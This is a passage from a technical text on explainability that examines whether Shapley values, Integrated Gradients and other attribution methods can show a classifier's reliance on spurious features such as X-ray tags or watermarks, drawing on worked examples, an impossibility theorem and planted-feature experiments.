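A model needs a complete input, so v has to fill in the features that are still hidden. The simplest way is to copy them from one reference input, called a baseline, such as an all-black image. The interventional version draws them from the data independently of the known features, which amounts to averaging over many baselines. The conditional version averages over the cases in the data that share the known values.

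Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and adds up the slope of the model's function f along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the two methods on f = (x₁ + x₂)³ with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1), where the output is 216. Revealing x₁ before x₂ raises the output from 0 to 125, and revealing it after x₂ raises the output from 1 to 216. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these two increases, 125 and 215, which is 170. The same calculation for x₂ averages 1 and 91, which gives 46.

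For Integrated Gradients, both slopes at a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input are 3(6α)² = 108α², which averages 36 over the path. Since x₁ changes by 5 and x₂ by 1, their scores are 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36. The methods divide the total differently, but both sets of scores add up to 216, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness.

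### Why an unused feature gets zero

Sundararajan and Najmi call a feature a "dummy" if it satisfies the global functional null, meaning that changing it never changes the model's output. Their dummy axiom requires an attribution method to give every dummy a score of zero.

Interventional Shapley values satisfy the axiom that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution. Suppose the output of f never changes with feature i. The value v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values from the input being explained and the other features take values drawn from the data. Adding i to S changes only the value of feature i in each of these inputs, so no output changes and v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Every term in the Shapley formula for i is a multiple of the difference between these two values, so the attribution is zero. The same argument works if the other features take their values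 from a single baseline instead of the data.

Raskutti and colleagues also give a proof for Integrated Gradients. If f never changes with feature i, its slope in that direction is zero everywhere on the path, so the integral is zero too.

A non-zero score from either method therefore proves reliance, as long as the calculation is exact. Estimating Shapley values from a random sample of orders preserves this guarantee, because every sampled change for an unused feature is exactly zero. Other shortcuts can break the guarantee. Bilodeau and colleagues note that for images, SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, blocks out groups of pixels together to save time. An unused pixel can then get a non-zero score because it is grouped with pixels the classifier uses.

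Like a flip test, neither method can tell model A, which ignores the tag, from model C, which never receives it.

### Why a zero score does not mean an unused feature

Consider a model with a single input x between 0 and 1 and the output f(x) = 4x(1 − x). This could be the predicted chance of a disorder that is most common at middling values of a blood test. With baseline 0 and input 1, Integrated Gradients gives

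(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ (4 − 8α) dα = 4 − 4 = 0.

The output rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint of the path and then falls back to 0, so the positive and negative slopes cancel. The score is therefore zero, even though the output depends only on x. The Shapley value with the same baseline is also zero, because f(1) − f(0) = 0.

Averaging over many baselines only moves the problem to other inputs. If the baselines are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average output is 2/3. The interventional Shapley value is then zero wherever f(x) = 2/3, for example at x ≈ 0.21, even though the curve is steep there, with a slope of about 2.3. With only one feature, completeness makes the score equal the output minus the average output, so a zero score means only that this patient's output is average.

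A linear model can also give a feature zero attribution while relying on it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional Shapley value for a linear model as βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is its value and μᵢ is its average. A patient of exactly average age therefore gets an attribution of zero for age, however heavily the model weights it.

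A feature's score can also be zero because its effects cancel across different sets of known features. The previous section described a classifier with three yes-or-no inputs that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calculates Shapley values for this classifier, with the features numbered differently. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the scores on the input (1, 1, 1) are 0.375 for x₂, 0.125 for x₃ and exactly 0 for x₁. Revealing x₁ raises the expected output by 0.25 when only x₂ is known and lowers it by 0.25 when only x₃ is known. These changes cancel, so x₁ scores 0 even though it determines which of the other two features the classifier uses.

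Integrated Gradients can miss reliance even when nothing cancels. Sundararajan and Najmi use the function min(x₁, x₂), again with baseline (0, 0) and input (5, 1). On the straight path x₁ is always the larger of the two, so its slope is zero throughout and x₂ gets all the credit. But lowering x₁ from 5 to 0.5 would lower the output from 1 to 0.5. The Shapley formula with the same baseline gives each feature 0.5. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which does not match its own formula.)

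A score of zero at every possible input would prove that the classifier f ignores the feature. Suppose that Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline gives feature i zero at every input, and that the slope of f with respect to i is continuous. The score is then zero at every point on the line from the baseline to any input, so the slope adds up to zero over every stretch of that line. This can happen only if the slope is zero all along the line. Since every input lies on such a line, the slope is zero everywhere, and f ignores feature i. A similar argument, adding one other feature at a time, works for Shapley values with a single baseline. But an analyst can calculate scores only for a sample of inputs, so a column of zeros, like a series of flip tests that change nothing, leaves open the possibility that the classifier uses the feature at other inputs.

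### Conditional Shapley values and unused features

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Take model A, which outputs 1 ("disease") if the lesion sign L is present and 0 otherwise, and an X-ray from the training hospital that has both the lesion sign and the tag T. The value function is the share of X-rays with the known features on which the model outputs "disease":

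| Known features | v for model A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | Half of all X-rays have the lesion sign |
| T | 0.82 | 82% of X-rays with the tag have the lesion sign |
| L | 1 | The model reads L |
| Both | 1 | The model reads L |

Revealing the tag first raises the value by 0.32, and revealing it second adds nothing. The tag therefore gets (0.32 + 0)/2 = 0.16, and the lesion sign gets (0.5 + 0.18)/2 = 0.34. The tag gets almost a third of the total attribution because it predicts the lesion sign elsewhere in the image.

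Interventional values break the link between the tag and the lesion sign. Knowing only the tag then leaves the value at 0.5, which gives the correct answer for both models:

| Model | Conditional: tag | Conditional: lesion sign | Interventional: tag | Interventional: lesion sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional scores also change when a model is used at a different hospital. Model A is the same program everywhere and always ignores the tag, but its tag score falls to 0 at a new hospital where the tag predicts the label no better than chance. At a hospital where the tag matches the label 10% of the time, the score is −0.16.

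Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example, with two features x and y and a model that outputs y². In almost all cases x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case both are 5 and the output is 25. Knowing x is 5 is enough to identify this case, so x and y each get half the difference between 25 and 2.5, or 11.25, although the model never uses x.

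They also tested a linear model that predicts diabetes progression, using data on 442 patients with ten features each. The training method left only three features with non-zero weights: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional method gave non-zero scores to the seven unused features, while Shapley values with a single baseline gave them all zero.

Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. If a patient shares no exact value with any other patient in the data, learning any one feature identifies that patient. Whichever feature is revealed first then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same score. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise would give sex and body mass index identical scores. Averaging over patients with similar values reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the scores depended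 on how similar the patients had to be, and that it was unclear how to set that threshold.

Conditional scores are useful because they depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur in the data, so its behaviour on impossible patients doesn't affect them. They therefore can't distinguish between models that agree on all inputs in the data, such as one that reads the tag on the image and one that reads an exact copy of the tag in the file header.

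### The model or the data

Chen and colleagues replied that neither version is wrong, because they measure different things. Interventional values are "true to the model" and show which inputs the model responds to. Conditional values are "true to the data" and also credit features that carry the same information as those inputs.

Chen and colleagues first demonstrated the difference between interventional and conditional values on survey data from 25,535 Americans. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict whether each person would die within five years. It did not receive body mass index, and the interventional value for body mass index was zero. The conditional value was not zero, because body mass index is correlated with the other features. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help expose a model that depends on a protected attribute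 through proxies, though they add that checking the correlations directly would also work. The conditional value is ambiguous evidence of reliance, because it would look similar if the model used body mass index directly.

To test how well the two versions describe a model, they trained a classifier to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their average values, starting from the top. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking, because some of the changes made under the conditional ranking were to features that the model barely used.

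The result was different when the question was which features affect the outcome in the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of their values plus noise. They then trained a model that tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value. But interventional values did about as well with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

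Interventional values are the clear choice for testing reliance because the question is about the model, and Chen and colleagues recommend them for most work that aims to explain a model. However, like permutation importance, these values use the model's outputs on unrealistic inputs. A non-zero score still proves that the model relies on the feature, but perhaps only for inputs that will never occur in a hospital.

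Later researchers have mostly accepted that several versions are legitimate and have asked others to state which one they use. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They note that the interventional and conditional versions agree in general only if the features are independent.

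Raskutti and colleagues likewise say that the meaning of a zero depends on the value function, and they also discuss causal Shapley values. These measure how the model's output would change if somebody changed a feature in the real world and the change affected other features. If smoking causes a cough and a model uses only the cough, changing whether a patient smokes would change the model's output, so smoking can get a non-zero causal score even though the model does not use it. The name "interventional Shapley values" can be confusing, because calculating them involves changing only the model's inputs, not the feature in the real world.

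### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem in the examples above is general. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near one input, for instance whether its output changes when feature j moves by up to δ. The user sees the attribution for that feature and has to choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output does not change" and "the output changes by at least ε".

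They measure success in the worst case. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output does not change, that the user correctly concludes this. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models whose output does change, that the user detects the change. The theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines.
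- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each read one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- Some baselines have values of feature j outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line segments further away. Networks of ReLU neurons can do this for any behaviour that is itself made of straight segments.

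Interventional Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional values, but these would need a different proof. Under the four conditions, every rule for interpreting the score satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Flipping a coin reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and so does always answering "the output changes", with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In the worst case, then, no way of interpreting the scores does better than guessing without them.

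The proof works because the score depends on the model's average output, which can be changed by altering the model only far from the input. Suppose a reading x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the patient's reading is 0. The user wants to know whether the output changes for readings between −0.5 and 0.5. Let b(x) be 0 in that range and 8(|x| − 0.5) outside it, so that its average is 1.

| Model | Behaviour near the patient | Average output | Score at x = 0 |
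|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flat | 0 | 0 |
| x | Rising | 0 | 0 |
| b(x) | Flat | 1 | −1 |
| x + b(x) | Rising | 1 | −1 |

Both kinds of behaviour occur with both scores, so a user can't infer the behaviour from either score. Multiplying b by a suitable constant gives any other score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works for any input and any pair of behaviours. To complete the proof, let h be the probability that a user who sees a score of 0 answers "the output changes". Specificity is at most 1 − h because of the flat model, and sensitivity is at most h because of the rising model, so their sum is at most 1.

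One of their main applications is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They define the task as deciding whether the output does not change at all when a feature varies over a small range near one input, or changes by at least ε. The bound applies directly to this task.

This is a local question, and a model can be flat near one X-ray but rely on the watermark elsewhere. Nearly the same argument shows that the bound also holds for the global question of whether the model ignores the watermark. Every model that ignores it scores 0, and so does at least one model that relies on it. But for the global question, a user who answers "relies" only when the score is non-zero is never wrong when giving that answer. This rule has a specificity of 1 and a worst-case sensitivity of 0, as expected if non-zero scores prove reliance and zeros prove nothing.

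A worst-case theorem does not show how often the scores mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of very simple models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 differed from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. A user would often conclude that increasing x lowers the output when it raises it.

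### Tests on trained networks

Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the theorem's counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples.

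To measure how sensitive a network was to a feature, the researchers made 20 copies of each example and changed the feature's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They counted the feature as important if this made the output vary more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. An attribution method passed the test if the features with large scores, positive or negative, were also important. A second task was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.

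Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. Integrated Gradients generally did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with zeros, but a user could not have known this in advance. Three methods that use only the neighbourhood of the input sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over nearby points) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to nearby points). On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data are simpler, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to what happens nearby.

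The comparison favours local methods to some extent, because the test concerns small changes, while Shapley values compare the input with the whole dataset. For images, each feature was a single pixel, which is much smaller than a hospital tag. The test also separates strong effects from weak ones and does not check whether any feature has no effect. But it is a fair test of whether a user can infer local sensitivity from the scores, which was usually not possible.

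A zero gradient is weak evidence that a model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always correctly describe a model's behaviour in a small enough neighbourhood of the input, but how small it must be depends on the model.

Their own advice is to define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model many times. Suppose the model's output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε within a range of length δ. If the output rises to ε somewhere inside the range, it must stay above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. Each random query therefore detects the change with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), and n queries achieve

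specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries have a 92% chance. The attribution methods can still fail when L is known, because the theorem's counterexamples include models with a limited rate of change.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features change together. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. This matches a success rate of 0.4¹⁰ per query, and at the same rate per pixel, a 20-pixel watermark would take about 200 million. Testers who know what the watermark looks like can avoid these extra queries by adding or removing the whole mark at once.

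### Features that a prediction does not need

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also criticize Shapley values, starting from a logical definition of relevance. They define an abductive explanation as a set of features that, when fixed at their current values, guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, with no superfluous feature in the set. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The contrastive explanations described in the previous section, which are the minimal sets of features that can change a prediction, together contain the same relevant features.

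Huang and Marques-Silva show that an irrelevant feature can get the largest Shapley value. One of their classifiers has four yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0, because three of them are 1. Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ guarantees this output, and no set that leaves out one of them does. The only abductive explanation is therefore {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and x₄ is irrelevant. With all 16 inputs equally likely, the Shapley value of x₄ comes from these changes in the average output:

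| Known before x₄ | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One of x₁, x₂, x₃ (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| Two of x₁, x₂, x₃ (3 sets) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 each |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The irrelevant feature's total is 0.17, while each of the three relevant features gets −0.12. Someone using the ranking to decide what to investigate would start with the one feature that makes no difference to this prediction.

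Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one on at least one input. An irrelevant feature ranks first on at least one input in 1.9% of the classifiers, or in 0.16% of all classifier-input pairs. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for any larger number of features, but they do not show how common the cases are among trained models.

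The two researchers conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. NeurIPS rejected the refutation paper in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a heavily revised version of the other paper.

One objection is that x₄ is irrelevant only to this one prediction. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the classifier outputs 1, and changing x₄ to 0 changes the output to 0. The model relies on x₄, so the dummy axiom does not apply and the non-zero score is correct evidence of reliance. Someone who saw only the logical explanation for (1, 1, 1, 1) might wrongly conclude that the model ignores x₄. To show that a model ignores a feature, one would have to show that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction on every input, which is equivalent to the global functional null.

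Another objection is that the score and the logical analysis measure different things. Learning that x₄ is 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, and the positive score correctly reflects this. Marques-Silva and Huang respond that supporters of Shapley values have claimed more. They quote earlier work stating that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of 0. The example refutes that claim if "influence" refers to the individual prediction. The claim holds only for features that never influence any prediction.

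Changing only the value function in the Shapley formula can repair the scores. Let v(S) be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it does not. Adding an irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, because every sufficient set contains an abductive explanation, and no abductive explanation includes an irrelevant feature. Irrelevant features therefore get exactly 0. Relevant features always get a positive score, because each of them completes at least one sufficient set. Fixing more features can never undo a guarantee, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones.

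In the four-feature example, the repaired scores are 1/3 each for x₁, x₂ and x₃, and 0 for x₄. For the classifier in which x₁ acts as a switch, the repaired scores on the input (1, 1, 1) are 2/3 for x₂ and 1/6 each for x₁ and x₃, so x₁ no longer gets zero.

With this value function, a zero does prove that the feature is irrelevant to the prediction being explained. But computing each v(S) now requires a proof about every input that shares the fixed features, which takes the kind of solver described in the previous section. A zero for the hospital tag on one X-ray also doesn't prove that the model ignores the tag on other X-rays.

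## Experiments on models whose reliance is known in advance

To check whether an attribution score is right, researchers need to know what the model relies on, and nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Researchers get around the problem by planting a feature in the training data so that one network has to use it to do well and another does not. They then remove the feature from test images to confirm that only the first network performs worse. Finally, they apply an explanation method to both networks. If the explanations look alike, the method does not distinguish a network that relies on the feature from one that ignores it.

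### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images of each combination, so the object carries no information about the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, and then tested both on images with one part missing:

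| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so each network falls to chance without the part of the image that its labels describe and loses no accuracy without the other part. But the scene network does not strictly ignore the objects. Removing them raises its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, so it must change some of the network's answers, perhaps only because it uncovers more of the scene. Yang and Kim therefore claim to know only the relative importance of the objects, which matter far more to the object network.

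Their model contrast score is relative too. They rescale each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and take the average attribution of the pixels inside the object. Averaging this over correctly classified images gives a number G for each network, and

model contrast score = G(object network) − G(scene network).

A good method should have a high score. Looking at the scene network alone would not be enough, because a useless method that gave every pixel zero would look perfect, and because different methods use different scales.

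TCAV, which tests a concept instead of scoring pixels, scored highest. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as dogs, and TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal state that separates them from other images. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the network's score for a class. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, came a close second. SmoothGrad came third, ahead of Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, which alters the slopes as it works backwards through the network.

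Yang and Kim also varied the degree of reliance. They trained ten scene networks, putting dogs in every image of one scene class (bamboo forest) for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. A dog therefore identified the scene for the first network but gave no information about it for the last. Removing the dogs cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first network, but only from 95% to 93% for the last. The TCAV and Grad-CAM scores for the dog closely followed this decline in reliance, while the other methods' scores changed much less. Guided backpropagation outlined the dog clearly for all ten networks.

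The ranking of attribution methods depends on the test. The plain gradient had a low contrast score, but it did best, along with Grad-CAM, when Yang and Kim checked whether a pasted object got less attribution than the scene pixels it covered. Both also did best on a test with a dog-shaped patch, tuned so that adding it to an image hardly changed the network's output. On over 80% of images, most of the other methods gave the patch much more attribution than the pixels it replaced. This may not be an error, because the effects of different parts of the patch may cancel, so adding half of it could still change the output.

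### Planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds correctly 97% of the time. They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all the attribution on the background. They measured the match with structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

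Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. With a second ideal map, which weighted the background by each method's own attributions for an empty background, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78, and the two that had scored lowest now scored highest. The scores depend heavily on the choice of ideal map, but the study's conclusion that most of the methods put attribution on the planted backgrounds is still reasonable.

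People made less use of the maps than these scores suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. Their median ratings were:

| Maps shown | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
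|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the second model highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended it. Testers more firmly rejected other faulty models, such as one trained on wrong labels, and mostly cited the wrong predictions as their reason. Testers who look for wrong predictions can miss a shortcut, because a model that uses one can be correct on every image they see.

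### Making reliance unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues object that these datasets don't force a network to use the planted feature. They trained a model on the birds and dogs and found that it did well with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. A map that highlighted the animal could therefore be correct. Similarly, a network can recognise a bamboo forest by its bamboo even if every bamboo forest contains a dog. Cutting out an animal also leaves an animal-shaped hole, which can reveal what was there.

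They solved this by making every other feature useless. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned each photograph a new label at random, and altered only the photographs with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. Nothing else in a photograph predicts its new label, so a network that doesn't use the watermark will be right half the time on average. On 200 test images, its chance of getting 95% right is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so a network that does so must be using the watermark.

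The same method can produce weaker reliance. If each photograph keeps its original label with probability r, the expected accuracy of a network that doesn't use the watermark can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. A network with higher expected accuracy must rely on the watermark to some extent, but it may also use the bird.

With random labels, nearly all the attribution should fall in the region where the alteration can occur. This holds for unaltered photographs too, because a missing watermark is as informative as a visible one. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurred edges, dimmed centres, and stripes of shifted colour or random noise. They kept the 70 networks that reached 95% accuracy and tested five attribution methods on them.

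The best method was a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from gradients. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in the correct region. A random map would put 40% there, because the region covered 40% of the image. No method came consistently close to 100%, and most located the correct region more easily when the watermark was visible than when it was missing. SHAP also did better with large watermarks than with small ones, although small ones are harder for people to find by themselves.

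Zhou and colleagues used the same approach on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. Networks trained on these reviews were over 97% accurate, so they must have relied on the articles. The networks used attention, which gives each word a weight when making a prediction, and many people read these weights as a measure of importance. In the first network, articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

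Developers can test an explanation method on a model whose reliance is known before using it on a real model. A hospital could give X-rays random labels, add a tag to all those with one particular label, train a network on them, and check whether the method highlights the tag. If it doesn't, the hospital shouldn't trust the method to detect reliance on tags in its real model. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a method that detects reliance on a tag may still miss reliance on a blur. Checking for false alarms requires another network that doesn't use the tag.

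### Known and unknown artifacts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included networks known to rely on a particular feature. They considered an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate this situation, they took X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and gave the images in one class a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

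They confirmed reliance with a flip test. They took images that had no artifact and that the model did not assign to the affected class, added the artifact, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of the images switched to that class, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for every artifact and class. A normal model therefore responds much less to the artifact than a spurious one, but it may still respond slightly.

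The study then used structural similarity to compare attribution maps from the two kinds of model. These are the results for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a tag as the artifact:

| Maps compared | What a high score means | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | The method finds a known tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
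| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | The maps give no warning if the tag is unknown | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal and spurious models on tagged images | The method raises false alarms | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

All four methods highlighted a known tag, but they also tended to highlight it for normal models. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also gave the most false alarms, which fits Yang and Kim's finding that it outlines a pasted dog whether or not the dog matters to the classification. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

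The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer, although scores of 0.35–0.39 mean that the two models' maps looked quite different. An engineer with only one model could not make this comparison. Even with two models, a difference would not show which one was faulty, and two normal models might also produce different maps.

TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes and raised fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers included the artifact among the concepts they tested. When they tested only medical concepts, the spurious and normal models gave similar results.

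The 2022 study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told a random group of them about possible artifacts and asked everyone to rate models on the same scale of 1 to 5. The median ratings for the spurious model were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about artifacts | Told about artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
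| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the artifacts and saw TCAV results tended to reject the model. Explanations lowered the ratings of people who had not been warned, but only to the middle of the scale. With influential training images, the drop may have reflected general caution, since these images also lowered the unwarned group's median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3.

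### Information that people miss

A person may miss a shortcut because the explanation contains no sign of it or because the signs are too subtle. To separate these possibilities, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart, using explanations from 70 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining networks. A score of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing.

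The Explainer Divergence Score is easier to interpret than structural similarity. When Cardozo and colleagues applied the 2022 study's three measures to maps of random noise, the maps scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on each. The same maps had an Explainer Divergence Score of 51%.

They tested real explanations on two sets of computer-drawn shapes, with a square, a stripe or random noise as the artifact. On three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the kind of network from an Integrated Gradients heatmap at least 98% of the time. This was true even for images that lacked the artifact and came from classes never linked to it, where people can see no obvious sign of a problem. On flat shapes, heatmaps gave scores of 72–83% overall but only 59–69% for these unaffected images. Lists of influential training images gave higher overall scores on the flat shapes, 80–89%.

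Explanations can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people overlook. But this only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier learned from 70 networks that relied on the same artifact. A user who doesn't know about the artifact, such as a hospital with one model and no suspected shortcut, has no such collection of examples.

The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance. Training on images with added noise, for example, could change a network's heatmaps even if the noise had no link to the label. Checking this requires another group of networks trained on images that contain the artifact equally often in every class.

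### Watermarks with and without a link to the label

Clark and colleagues included such a group in their experiment with watermarked cats and dogs. The watermark was more common on dogs in the confounded training set, equally common on both species in the balanced set, and absent from a third set. They trained 25 networks on each kind of data and tested every network on all three kinds. The average AUROC scores were:

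| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first group had learned the watermark as a shortcut to species. Clark and colleagues then made two versions of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and explained the networks' predictions with five attribution methods. These were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the neurons of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. One LRP variant used the same settings as a well-known study that found a watermark on photographs of horses.

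For each map, they calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = (average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area) / (average attribution per pixel in the whole image)

The averages ignore the sign of each attribution. In all three groups of networks, RIW was around 2 for images with the watermark and around 1 for images without it. If the methods revealed shortcuts, RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

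The table below shows how much of the variation in RIW each factor explains (R²). The first column of results covers all three groups, and the second compares only the confounded and balanced networks.

| Method | Whether the watermark is visible | Whether training was confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
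| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

Training explains more, between 8% and 31%, when the third group is included. But this is mainly because the watermark got the most importance in networks trained on images without watermarks, which could not have learned it as a shortcut.

The 2–3% figures somewhat understate the effect of confounded training, because the calculation includes images with and without the watermark, and visibility therefore accounts for most of the variation. In the comparison of confounded and balanced networks, visibility explains 61–70% of the variation, and the type of training explains 5–10% of the rest. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks. Somebody could detect this difference by comparing many networks of both kinds, but it is too small to be much use for judging a single network.

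A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a network, produced a similar pattern. Clark and colleagues therefore argue that the maps mostly reflect salience, meaning how much something stands out in the image. To test whether brightness or sharp edges mattered more, they reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks.

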